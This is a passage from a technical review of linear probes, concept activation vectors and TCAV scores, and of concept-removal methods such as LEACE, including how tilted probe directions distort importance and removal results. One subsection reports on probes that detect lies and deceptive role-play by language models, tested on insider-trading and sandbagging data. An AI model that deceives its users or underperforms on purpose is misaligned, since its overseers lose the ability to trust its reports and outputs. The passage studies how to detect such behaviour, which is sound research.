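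The transfer test gives this reply some support. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on DINOv3 activations from one drawing style and tested them on another. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.65 across styles, compared with 0.91 within a style. For an untrained network, it was 0.23 across styles and 0.51 within a style. The pretrained directions partly transferred between styles, although the positions accounted for only about 28% of the variance of these activations. Kutluozen and colleagues expect that using directions from low-scoring representations to change a model's behaviour will work on data like the training set but less well on new combinations and other unfamiliar data. They did not test this.

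To show that a low-variance direction matters to the model, we also need evidence that later layers use it. Forward and reverse R² depend only on the activations and the labels, so they are the same whether or not later layers use the direction. Shi and colleagues describe a result in which suitable random one-layer networks make the logical AND of every pair of yes-or-no inputs linearly readable. A probe for any of these ANDs can be accurate even if the rest of the network doesn't use that AND.

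## Testing whether a probe has found the intended concept

Held-out examples usually contain the same correlations as the training examples, so a probe meant to detect horses can score well on both by detecting pasture. A useful test has to separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it.

### Inserting the concept

The most direct test is to add the concept to an input and measure how the activation moves. Pahde and colleagues built three image datasets that allow this:

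- Timestamps: they printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions.
- Brightness: they brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups.
- Bird parts: they generated images of ten kinds of artificial bird, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and chose the other parts at random.

They trained networks to recognise the diagnosis, age group or kind of bird, then computed each test image's activation with and without the concept. They took the difference, g, as the true direction for that image. For the birds, they removed the concept by swapping the defining part for another, so g is the change in activation from one wing or beak to another. They measured an estimated vector's alignment as its average cosine similarity with g over all the images.

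As described earlier, the difference of means aligned better, while a support vector machine separated the examples better. This trade-off was measured across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image-recognition network. Other classifiers and two other networks showed the same trends.

The classifiers were misaligned partly because of the scale of the activations. When the researchers divided each entry by its largest value, the classifiers' alignment improved, though it stayed below that of the difference of means. As in the cat and happiness example, entries on very different scales make the classifier's weights point in a different direction from the displacement. Without a penalty, rescaling helps only if the directions are also compared in the rescaled coordinates, because converting the weights back restores the original vector.

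The test favours the difference of means by design. The vector with the highest average cosine is the average of the g's after each is scaled to length 1, which is nearly a difference of means over paired images. (This maximum can be well below 1. If each g is the sum of a common vector v and an equally long perpendicular part that varies from image to image, no vector scores above 0.71.) The result therefore confirms, in trained networks, that the two estimators have different targets. Pahde and colleagues suggest using classifier weights to detect whether a concept is present.

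Good alignment in this test rules out a vector that points away from the effect of the edit. But the edit has to represent the concept accurately, which is easier for a timestamp than for a natural property. The researchers automatically cut real plasters, rulers and pen marks out of skin photographs and pasted them onto other images. They describe evaluation with these automatic outlines as error-prone.

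### Finding where the probe responds

Objects in ordinary photographs, the concepts in *Probing the Probes*, are harder to insert. Since probes trained without any image of the object had been almost as accurate as ordinary ones, the researchers looked for the parts of the image that raised a probe's score. In a convolutional network, the activation is a grid of positions with the same set of entries, called channels, at each. The probe's score therefore splits into one contribution per position:

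w_p·h_p + b/P

where w_p and h_p are the parts of w and h at position p, and P is the number of positions. The contributions add up exactly to w·h + b, and laying them over the photograph gives a localisation map.

The maps showed that probes for cars often responded to wheels and stretches of road. Probes for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there is a sign of an outdoor photograph. But in late layers, the entries at one position depend on a large part of the image, so the cue may not be exactly where the map is brightest.

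The researchers also propose three kinds of metric:

- Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test images after replacing the background with a random image that doesn't contain the concept.
- The segmentation score is the share of the map's positive contributions that fall inside the object's outline.
- Augmentation robustness is 1 minus the average of |cos(w, Δ)|, where Δ is the change in the activation when an edit leaves the object in place. The edits were flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise and replacing the background.

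Several probe designs were compared, each trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without. A segmentation probe learns from outlines of the object to predict which positions contain it. A mixed probe averages the vectors from logistic regression and segmentation. Pooled probes use the same weights at every position, so they can't favour one part of the image.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
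|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

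Guessing gives 50%, so replacing the background removes most of logistic regression's gain over chance. Some of the loss may come from the pasted images, which look unlike anything in the network's training data and may disturb its representation of the object. This affects all the probes, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute figures.

Pooling improved almost every score. Segmentation probes had the best hard accuracy, but they need outlines and work only for concepts that occupy a definite part of the image. Their high segmentation scores are weaker evidence that they found the intended concept, because the score measures nearly the same thing as their training objective.

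A random vector would score about 0.997 on robustness, higher than every probe in the table, because in a layer with 100,000 entries it is almost perpendicular to any given change in the activation. High robustness is therefore informative only for a probe that also detects the concept.

The difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy, although it did best in the timestamp experiments. Pahde and colleagues inserted their concepts into images regardless of what else the images showed, at least within a class. Photographs of horses, in contrast, tend to include pasture, and averaging more photographs does not remove that correlation from the difference of means. As the training set grew from 10 to 250 images per class, logistic regression and segmentation became more accurate, but the difference of means did not. Hard accuracy also measures detection, which gives a classifier's weights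 an advantage.

### Related concepts

To test whether a vector also responds to other concepts, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a dataset of artificial images, each containing four objects of various colours, shapes and textures. They trained one network on images with every combination, a second on images where only triangles could be red, and a third on images where all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles. For each concept they trained 30 vectors, each with a different random contrast set, and averaged the cosines between the vectors for different concepts. The vectors for red and triangle showed no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two vectors for red.

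A high cosine between two concepts' probe directions is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. The probing images followed the same rules as the training images, so the choice of probing images alone could have made the directions similar, even if the network represented the concepts separately.

Negative cosines are also ambiguous. The vectors for red and blue pointed partly in opposite directions. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to how the network encodes mutually exclusive colours, but the contrast images could produce the same result. Suppose k colours have perpendicular displacements of equal length and are equally common in the contrast set. The difference of means for red is then red's displacement minus the average of all k, and its cosine with the vector for blue is −1/(k − 1). This gives −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six, and the researchers did find weaker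 negative cosines in the version of Elements with more colours.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) averages each concept's cosine similarities to all the others into one orthogonality score. This can hide a serious overlap with a single concept. With 40 concepts, a cosine of 0.9 with one and 0 with the rest gives an average of only about 0.02. Scoring labelled examples of the other concept is a more direct test. If blue triangles score no higher than blue squares on the vector for red, we can rule out a response to triangles, at least among blue objects.

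Nicolson and colleagues also applied the cosine test to a network that detects melanoma. For medical concepts such as "regular vascular structures", probes trained against random images were only 50–65% accurate. Training them against images that lacked the structures raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the vector for regular structures was then most similar to the vector for irregular ones. They concluded that the vectors did not represent the intended concepts and advised against interpreting importance scores based on them.

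The shared contrast set could explain the positive cosine, as they suggest. Both vectors include the difference between lesions with and without visible vessels, so even perfect estimates could have one. Training a probe to distinguish regular from irregular structures would remove that shared part and leave the difference in regularity.

### Different layers and image locations

A concept may not have matching vectors in different layers. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding the first to an activation in an earlier layer has the same effect, for every input, as adding the second in a later layer. They prove that two vectors can be consistent only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly each time the first vector is added.

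Standard networks break this condition because they replace negative numbers with zero. If the first vector adds 2 to an entry of 3, the output rises from 3 to 5, but if the entry is −1, the output rises only from 0 to 1. No single vector in the next layer can produce both changes.

In ResNet-50, ordinary vectors for stripes in two layers matched each other better than random vectors did, but worse than the best vector found by direct optimisation, which still did not match exactly. Some mismatch is therefore not a reason to reject a probe, unlike a mismatch as large as that of random vectors.

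Disagreement between layers about the sign of a concept's effect is more worrying, and testing only one layer would not reveal it. For each pair of concept and class, the researchers compared TCAV scores with those of random vectors at several layers. They then computed a consistency score that is 1 if the layers all agree on whether the concept raises or lowers the class output, and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for eight layers of ResNet-50, where coin flips would average 0.27. Still, 14% of the ResNet-50 pairs scored 0.5 or less, which means at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

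*GCAV* (2025) combines the vectors from different layers into one and reports much less variation between layers. Combining the vectors would increase agreement even if the original ones represented the wrong concept, so a check for agreement between layers should use the separate vectors.

Nicolson and colleagues tested whether a concept vector depends on image location by computing the length of the vector's part at each position. For stripes, the lengths in individual vectors varied across positions in patterns that differed between random contrast sets, and averaging over the sets evened them out. When the training images showed stripes only at the edges or only in the middle, the lengths were largest in the matching region.

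If the parts of a probe vector for different image locations have unequal lengths, this can show that the probe favors one location, but it can also do so when the lengths are equal. For example, a vector with weight 1 on the left and −1 on the right has equal lengths on both sides, but its score depends entirely on where the concept appears. Moving the concept around in test images and comparing the scores will reveal this.

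### New datasets and repeated samples

A probe that works on a new dataset can't have relied only on cues that the new data lack. *Rift* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, perfectly separated lies from true answers about two other subjects (AUROC of 1). However, all the datasets used the same template to produce lies, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template's surface structure. A stricter test would be to train the probe on one format of deception and evaluate it on another.

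A probe can also fail to transfer even when the training data contain a direction that would have worked. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on deceptive and honest role-play by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on a dataset about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on these test datasets reached 0.87–0.95.

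They then projected the role-play activations onto small sets of their principal components. With 8–15 components chosen for their performance on the test dataset, probes trained only on role-play reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging. The ordinary probe had apparently put too much weight on surface features of the role-play.

This selection used labels from the test datasets, so it shows that a transferable direction existed but not how to find one for unfamiliar data. A second method, which used no test data, had a language model describe each component and rate how general it seemed. This raised the AUROC to 0.881 for insider trading but only to 0.662 for sandbagging.

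How a probe fails can show what it detects. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues built a dataset in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as a lie. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Reversing its sign would give about 0.72, so the probe had probably learned factual truth with the labels swapped.

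Agreement between probes trained on different samples tests for sampling error, provided that both the concept examples and the comparison examples change. Nicolson and colleagues used the same concept images for all 30 of a concept's vectors, so agreement among the vectors can't reveal errors that come from those images. Wenkmann and Garreau found that enlarging the concept set made both the vectors and the concept sensitivities more stable. Resampling can't reveal a correlation that is present in every sample.

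### Checking one concept

In Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma example, one concept was "dark borders", meaning blacked-out rectangles in a skin photograph. They carried out the first three of the following checks, and a researcher could add the other three:

1. Measure accuracy. Probes for dark borders and two other image artefacts were about 80–90% accurate, so the activations contained a usable signal.
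2. Look at the locations. In earlier layers, the vector was longest at the top of the image. Borders can appear on any side, so the vector may have represented "dark border at the top".
3. Correct the examples and repeat. Random horizontal and vertical flips of the probing images improved accuracy but barely evened out the lengths. The researchers concluded that the network itself encodes dark borders asymmetrically.
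4. Insert the concept. Black rectangles are easy to paint onto clean photographs, so we can measure the average displacement separately for each side. Suppose the displacements for top and bottom borders are perpendicular and equally long, and 90% of the training borders are at the top. The difference of means then has an alignment of 0.99 with the top displacement and 0.11 with the bottom one. Balancing the two positions gives 0.71 with each, and no vector can exceed 0.71 with both, so the concept would need two vectors.
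5. Test related concepts. If photographs with dark corners but no borders score as high as those with borders, the vector responds to dark edges in general.
6. Change the data. Training on separate halves of the concept and contrast images measures sampling error. Testing on photographs from another clinic can then expose cues specific to the original collection, such as a camera that adds borders and also gives the skin a particular tint.

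## How misalignment changes gradient-based importance scores

A probe that detects stripes does not show that stripes matter to the network's answer. To find out, Kim and colleagues use the gradient g of a class score, such as the network's score for "zebra", with respect to the activation h. The gradient lists how fast the score changes with each entry of h. For a concept vector w of length 1, they define the concept sensitivity as

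g·w = the limit of [score(h + εw) − score(h)] / ε as ε shrinks to 0

The gradient g usually differs between inputs, so each zebra photograph has its own sensitivity, g·w. The TCAV score ("testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of a class's inputs whose sensitivity is positive. Only the sign of the sensitivity matters, so 0.001 counts as much as 10.

Kim and colleagues added a significance test because even a random set of images yields a vector. They train the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, against a new batch of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless vector.

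### The effect of an angle error

Let v be the true concept direction, scaled to length 1, and let w be an estimate at an angle θ to it. We can split w into a part along v and a part along a perpendicular direction r, the stray direction:

w = cos θ · v + sin θ · r

The sensitivity splits in the same way:

g·w = cos θ (g·v) + sin θ (g·r)

The first term is the true sensitivity, slightly reduced. The second has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.1 and the sensitivity along the stray direction is −0.3:

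| Angle θ | Alignment | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.100 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.046 |
| 18.4° | 0.95 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.87 | −0.063 |
| 45° | 0.71 | −0.141 |
| 73° | 0.29 | −0.258 |

The measured sensitivity changes sign when tan θ exceeds 0.1/0.3. This happens at about 18 degrees, where the alignment is still 0.95. The last row uses the median angle between weights and pattern for the reasoning probes in LLaMA. If the stray sensitivity were +0.3, the sign would be correct, but a 30-degree error would raise the measured sensitivity from 0.1 to 0.237.

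The amount of error an importance score can tolerate depends on the error's direction. If the gradient g has length 1 and 4,096 entries, its inner product with a random direction is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. An error in a random direction would have to exceed about 81 degrees to flip the sign of a true sensitivity of 0.1. In the worst case, where r points opposite to the rest of the gradient, an error of 6 degrees flips the sign.

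Covariance tilts the classifier's direction systematically, because the classifier subtracts other features that vary in the examples. The network may use those same features. In the example of texts about cats and happiness, suppose a class score equals z₁ + 3z₂, so both concepts raise it. Its gradient is (1, 2) for every text. The sensitivity along the displacement for cats, (1, 0), is 1. Along the read-out direction (1, −1), scaled to length 1, it is −0.71, because a step in that direction also removes happiness. The TCAV score for cats is therefore 1 with the displacement and 0 with the read-out direction.

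### Tests with known importance

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. The captions were always right for one network and increasingly unreliable for the others. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed roughly how far each network relied on the image. For cabs, both the TCAV score for the image concept and the accuracy were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. Scores based on ordinary classifier weights can therefore track large differences in importance, though four networks and two reported classes are weak evidence about smaller ones.

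Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional case in which the model's correct sensitivity to a concept is exactly zero. A linear model separates two classes with the weight vector (1, −1). Some examples of one class also contain a concept that moves them along (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the weights, so it does not affect the output. The researchers added a distractor, meaning random variation along one line, and rotated that line through 180 degrees. The sensitivity along the difference of means stayed at zero at every angle, while the sensitivity along a support vector machine's weights rose and fell as the angle changed.

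The formula for an ideal classifier shows how large this effect can be. Let τ be the distractor's angle to the concept, measured towards the model's weight vector. If the distractor has variance 1 and the remaining noise has variance σ² in every direction, the classifier tilts away from the distractor by an angle whose tangent is

sin τ cos τ / (σ² + sin² τ)

With σ² = 0.1 and the distractor at 45 degrees, the tilt is 40 degrees and the sensitivity is −0.91. Moving the distractor to 135 degrees changes the sensitivity to +0.91. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the TCAV score is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, even though the concept has no effect.

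Their second test used concepts that must matter: the defining parts of their artificial birds, from a dataset called FunnyBirds. Every class should therefore have a TCAV score far from 0.5 for its own part. They measured

ΔTCAV = |TCAV score − 0.5|

which is at most 0.5, and averaged it over the classes. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means reached the full 0.5. Four kinds of classifier (lasso, logistic regression, ridge regression and a support vector machine) did not. Maps of g·w split by image position suggest why. With the difference of means, the positive contributions sat on the defining part. With classifier weights, contributions of both signs covered the image, and for some wings the negative ones outweighed the positive ones.

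In ResNet18, however, every estimator scored a perfect 0.5. Pahde and colleagues point out that the sensitivity was positive across the whole image, so noise in irrelevant regions did less damage. There may be a simpler explanation. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, note that if the rest of the network is linear, moving along a fixed vector has the same effect on every input. After its last block, ResNet18 only averages over positions and applies one linear layer. If the activations came from that point, any vector would have a TCAV score of 0 or 1 unless it was exactly perpendicular to the gradient. Both values give a ΔTCAV of 0.5, so even a random vector would have had a perfect score.

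The FunnyBirds test also contains no concept that should score 0.5, so it can't penalise a method for rating every concept as important. Tails and feet never define a class, so they could have served as controls.

### Why more examples may not settle the score

With more random contrast examples, the concept vector varies less between samples, and so does each sensitivity, because g·w is linear in w. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of the sensitivity falls as 1/N, where N is the number of contrast examples. But they find that the variance of the TCAV score often falls at first and then levels off.

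They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. Let μ be an input's sensitivity to the limiting vector and let τ now stand for the standard error of its estimate. The estimate is positive with probability Φ(μ/τ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. If τ = 1/√N, the probabilities are:

| Limiting sensitivity μ | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
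|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 54% | 62% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An input with μ = 0 keeps flipping between positive and negative no matter how precise the vector becomes. Borderline inputs also share the same vector, so their flips are correlated and don't average out over a large class.

Whether the variance of the score levels off permanently depends on the class. If the sensitivities are spread smoothly around zero, the share of inputs within one standard error of zero keeps shrinking, and the variance eventually falls as 1/N too. If every input has the same gradient and the concept is neutral, all the sensitivities change sign together, so the score is always 0 or 1 and its variance stays at 0.25.

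Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curves for an early layer of ResNet-50 suggest that part of the problem lies in the vectors themselves:

| Estimator | Vector variance left at N = 300 | TCAV variance left at N = 300 | Standard deviation of the TCAV score at N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 28% | 0.04 |
| Support vector machine | 63% | 66% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 5% | 10% | 0.02 |

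The percentages are relative to N = 10. The support vector machine's score hardly stabilised because its vector hardly did. For the other two estimators, the score kept about twice as large a share of its variance as the vector did, as we would expect if borderline inputs also affect the score. Deviations this small rarely matter, but in the first layer of the census model, the support vector machine's score for the concept "female" still had a standard deviation of 0.27 at N = 300, so one run could give 0.7 and the next 0.4.

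### Several vectors or one smooth score

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples into m batches, training a vector on each and averaging the m TCAV scores, rather than training one vector on all the examples. If the batches are independent and the variance of a single score no longer depends much on its batch size, the variance of the average falls as 1/m. In a test with 2,000 random images, dividing them into more batches made the average more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau give the opposite advice for applications that need the vector itself.

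*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) argues against splitting the examples into m batches. Each batch vector uses 1/m of the data, so its sensitivities have a standard error of τ√m instead of τ. For an input with mean sensitivity μ, the expected share of positive results is then Φ(μ/(τ√m)), which is closer to 0.5 than the Φ(μ/τ) of a single vector computed from all the data. Averaging over batches makes the score more repeatable but also makes clear effects look weaker.

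They keep one vector, trained on all the data, and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α g·w) over the class's inputs

A sensitivity far from zero still counts as nearly 0 or 1, but one near zero counts as about 0.5. As α grows, the score approaches the ordinary TCAV score, and as α shrinks to zero, it approaches 0.5 for everything. They propose two settings, each calculated separately for every input:

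- α = 1/(τ√(m − 1)) gives the same expected score as averaging m batches.
- α = 1/τ gives the probability that μ is positive, for someone who had no prior expectation about μ.

The standard error comes from τ² = gᵀCg, where C is the covariance of the estimated vector. For the difference of means, C = S₊/n₊ + S₋/n₋, where S₊ and S₋ are the covariances of the two groups and n₊ and n₋ are their numbers of examples.

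For one input whose sensitivity lies one standard error above zero, with m = 5, the formulas give:

| Method | Expected score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, ordinary TCAV | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Five batches, averaged | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| One vector, α = 1/(2τ) | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| One vector, α = 1/τ | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The third row matches the second with less noise because the smooth score averages out the randomness of dividing the data. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, with the matching α, the smooth score equals the average that the batch method would give over all the batch vectors consistent with the pooled vector. Dividing the data only adds random scatter around that average, so the batch method's variance is never lower than the smooth score's. The proof covers the score for a whole class, but it assumes Gaussian vectors with a known covariance. That assumption holds for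 the difference of means if the activations are Gaussian, the batches are equal and we know C. With an estimated C, the guarantee is no longer exact.

Neither recommended setting removes the instability of neutral inputs. At μ = 0 and α = 1/τ, an input's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 regardless of sample size. The matching setting with m = 5 has a variance of 0.032, compared with 0.05 for five batches and 0.25 for ordinary TCAV. Making the variance vanish as N grows requires holding α fixed, but the score would then no longer be a calibrated probability.

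Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten species and 40 to 400 examples per vector. They drew 250 samples for each setting and used the difference of means throughout. The matching smooth score had the lowest variance and closely followed the five-batch average, while ordinary TCAV varied most. The ranking of concepts barely changed between a smooth score and the method it approximates. The smooth score is therefore a better choice than averaging several runs of the difference of means, since it gives nearly the same answer from one vector. The case is weaker for classifiers because their small-sample weights may differ systematically from their large-sample weights.

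### Precise scores for a misaligned vector

All these methods reduce the scatter of w around its own limit. If that limit is not v, the score becomes a more precise measure of sensitivity along the wrong direction. In the earlier example at 30 degrees, the true sensitivity is 0.1 but the measured one is −0.063. With a standard error of 0.02, the smooth score at α = 1/τ is 0.001. An analyst would conclude that the concept almost certainly lowers the class score, when it actually raises it. The probability is correct for the sign of g·w in the limit, which here differs from the sign of g·v.

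Averaging over runs doesn't help either, because it cancels only errors that differ between runs. All the runs share the tilt from covariance, the source of contrast examples, and usually the concept photographs. If each run in the example had a standard error of 0.05, the average over many runs would approach 0.10 for such inputs, not 1.

In the bird experiment, some attributes are more common in certain species, so the difference between all birds with an attribute and all birds without it partly reflects species. As a second reference, Schnoor and colleagues computed the difference within each species and averaged the results. As the number of examples grew, the variance of every score fell, but the error of some smooth scores relative to this reference rose slightly. They conclude that smoothing cannot remove this confounding from the vector.

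The t-test has the same limitation, because it checks only whether the score is consistently different from 0.5. In Pahde and colleagues' two-dimensional case, a classifier with a large tilt would score 0 in almost every run and pass the test. The test does filter out vectors whose scores vary from run to run, and Kim and colleagues report that it removed some spurious high scores for dots in the zebra class.

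Pfau and colleagues tried the t-test on pairs that seem unrelated, colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks, and every result was significant. They propose a permutation test instead, which shuffles the labels of the concept images, trains vectors on the shuffled labels, and counts how often those vectors score at least as far from 0.5 as the vector trained on the correct labels. For texture and sharks, this reduced the share of significant TCAV results from 100% to 60%, before any correction for multiple tests. Nobody knows whether the network ignores texture in shark photographs, so some of these results may be genuine. A permutation test is better at ruling out noise but can't detect misalignment, since a vector that represents pasture instead of horses will also score further from 0.5 than vectors trained on shuffled labels.

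### Finite steps instead of gradients

Even when the concept vector is right, a gradient describes only the effect of an infinitesimally small change in the activation. Suppose a class score is max(0, h₁ − 0.5), where h₁ is the first entry of the activation. For a text about neither cats nor happiness, h₁ is 0 and the gradient is also 0, but adding the full displacement for cats, (1, 0), raises the score to 0.5.

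Pfau and colleagues therefore take a finite step of length α along the vector and measure the change in the predicted probability p of the class:

p(h + αw) − p(h)

They tested this on images of lymph node tissue. In training, they had increased the contrast of the cancerous samples so that the network would learn to use contrast. They then measured how much contrast mattered for each test image by changing it by 3%. Given a pair of images, their method correctly identified the one more sensitive to contrast 92% of the time, compared with 45% for the gradient-based sensitivity, which is slightly worse than guessing. At three later layers, the figures were 83–91% and 68–70%. On images of clothes with artificial textures, the figures were 64% and 53%.

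The finite step probably isn't the main reason for this advantage. With a step 100 times shorter, the method still ordered 81% of the tissue pairs correctly, and between those two lengths the average change in probability grew in proportion to the step. The network's response was therefore close to linear on average, and gradients work well in that case. The choice of output is a likelier reason, because the true effects were changes in probability, which are small when the network is already confident. Pfau and colleagues describe their gradient-based score as a cosine similarity, which also discards the gradient's length.

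A finite step also needs a sensible length. The length of the difference of means is a reasonable choice because it estimates how far the concept moves the activation, which the length of a classifier's weights does not. However, changing the step's length can't correct a wrong direction. For example, if the class score is z₁ + 3z₂, a step of any length along the read-out direction for cats lowers the score, even though adding cats to the text raises it.

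## How misalignment changes the effect of removing or adding a concept

Concept sensitivity describes the effect of a tiny step along a concept vector. Researchers can also change an activation substantially and watch what the model does. To remove a concept, they usually project out a vector w of length 1:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

To remove a concept, researchers subtract the activation h's component along the probe direction w. This sets the score w·h to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. To add a concept, which is called steering, they add a multiple of w to h. If removing the concept lowers the model's accuracy, or adding it produces the matching behaviour, they conclude that the model uses the concept. Both inferences depend on the direction of w.

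### Projecting out a tilted vector

Suppose the first entry of an activation encodes the gender of the person a text describes, and the second encodes how strongly the text suggests a certain profession, so h = (z₁, z₂). The direction for gender is (1, 0). Because the two properties occur together in the training data, the probe for gender points along (2, 1), which is 27 degrees off. Projecting out the probe's vector gives

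h′ = (0.2z₁ − 0.4z₂, 0.8z₂ − 0.4z₁)

Projecting out (1, 0) would have given (0, z₂). Here the second entry has lost a fifth of the profession signal and gained a gender signal. Suppose a classifier uses only the second entry and outputs "yes" when it is positive. Before the projection, two texts with z₂ = 0.4 and opposite genders (z₁ = 1 and z₁ = −1) both scored 0.4. Afterwards they score −0.08 and 0.72, so the classifier's output, which did not depend on gender before, is now "no" for the first text and "yes" for the second. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the same failure with gender and profession.

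Part of the gender signal also remains. Both entries of h′ are multiples of 2z₂ − z₁. If z₁ and z₂ are each 1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common, a suitable threshold on 2z₂ − z₁ identifies gender 75% of the time.

### Repeated projection

One projection often leaves a concept readable, so researchers train a linear probe, project out its weights, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. This is called iterative null-space projection, because a probe's null space is the set of vectors it scores as zero. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses it to test whether a model relies on a concept. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes the method as flattening the activations along each probe's direction until a linear probe can no longer detect the concept. If the model's accuracy on its main task then drops, researchers take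 this as evidence that the model used the concept.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this can go wrong from the first round. They assume the conditions of their maximum-margin lemma, so separate groups of entries encode the concept and the main task, and the first probe gives some weight to the main-task entries. Then:

- If the probe also gives weight to the concept entries, the projection mixes the two groups, and no later projection can separate them.
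- If the probe gives no weight to the concept entries, the projection damages the main-task information and leaves the concept untouched.
- Each further projection shortens an activation, provided that the new probe is not a combination of earlier ones and the activation has some component along it. After enough rounds, nothing may be left.

In the two-dimensional example, the second probe has to lie along the only remaining direction. Projecting out that direction leaves (0, 0), which removes the profession signal along with gender.

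Any method that keeps deleting directions will eventually delete everything, so the third result is less serious than it sounds. Normally one would stop when the probes do no better than chance. But a probe can also use main-task information that is correlated with the concept, so the probes may not fall to chance until that information has been deleted too.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on trained classifiers like those described earlier, which gained nothing from using the concept, so removing it should not have affected them. They used the number-word and contradiction datasets and two sets of tweets, one with the author's gender as the concept and the other with the author's race. On the number-word texts, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and it fell faster when the concept and the main-task label were more strongly correlated. On the contradiction task, it fell to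 chance at every level of correlation except zero. On both sets of tweets, it ended below 60%.

Stopping early didn't solve the problem. When the labels in the number-word texts agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to drop in about the seventh round of removal. By then, changing a text's length (the concept) shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal, so the intervention had made the classifier depend on the concept.

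Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains a network so that a probe for the concept fails. This also made a clean classifier rely on the concept.

### Removing the difference of means

*LEACE* (2023) identifies which direction has to go. Suppose we replace each activation h with Ph + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes all linearly readable information exactly when

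Pd = 0

where d is the difference of means. "All linearly readable information" means that no linear probe, under any convex loss, can do better than one that ignores the activation.

The condition makes the two class means equal. By Jensen's inequality, replacing a probe's scores with their class averages can't raise its loss. When the class means are equal, both classes have the same average score, so a constant score does at least as well as any probe. If the means differ, a small weight vector along d improves on a constant under logistic loss. Projecting out a probe's weights satisfies the condition only if those weights are parallel to d, so null-space projection needs many rounds, while projecting out d needs one.

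Many matrices satisfy Pd = 0. *LEACE* derives the one that changes the activations least on average. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [u·(h − m)] d, with u = Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where m is the mean activation and Σ the covariance of all the activations. This formula uses both kinds of direction. It measures the concept with the ideal probe and subtracts it along the difference of means. With the four equally common texts about cats and happiness, the options for removing cats compare as follows:

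| Edit | What remains of the displacement for cats, (1, 0) | What remains of the displacement for happiness, (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Project out the read-out direction (1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Project out the displacement (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| *LEACE* | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Removing a concept can still distort another concept that co-occurs with it. In the earlier example of two concepts with a correlation of 0.8, h = (z₁, z₂), and removing the first concept with *LEACE* leaves (0, z₂ − 0.8z₁). A classifier that reads only the second entry now depends on the first concept. In the 90% of examples where the two concepts agree, the magnitude of its score falls from 1 to 0.2, so a little noise would cause errors. No method can remove all linear information about z₁ and leave z₂ intact, because z₂ alone predicts z₁ with 90% accuracy.

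### What a drop in accuracy shows

A drop in accuracy after removal is therefore weak evidence that a model used a concept. Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers would all have failed the amnesic test, even though they didn't use the concept. A drop is more convincing if the same procedure doesn't lower a clean classifier's accuracy, a check Kumar and colleagues recommend. Removing a concept from balanced examples also helps, since d then contains less of the other concepts. Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the model ignored the concept, because a tilted projection can leave enough of it for the model to use. Even after a perfect linear removal, later layers may recover the concept non-linearly.

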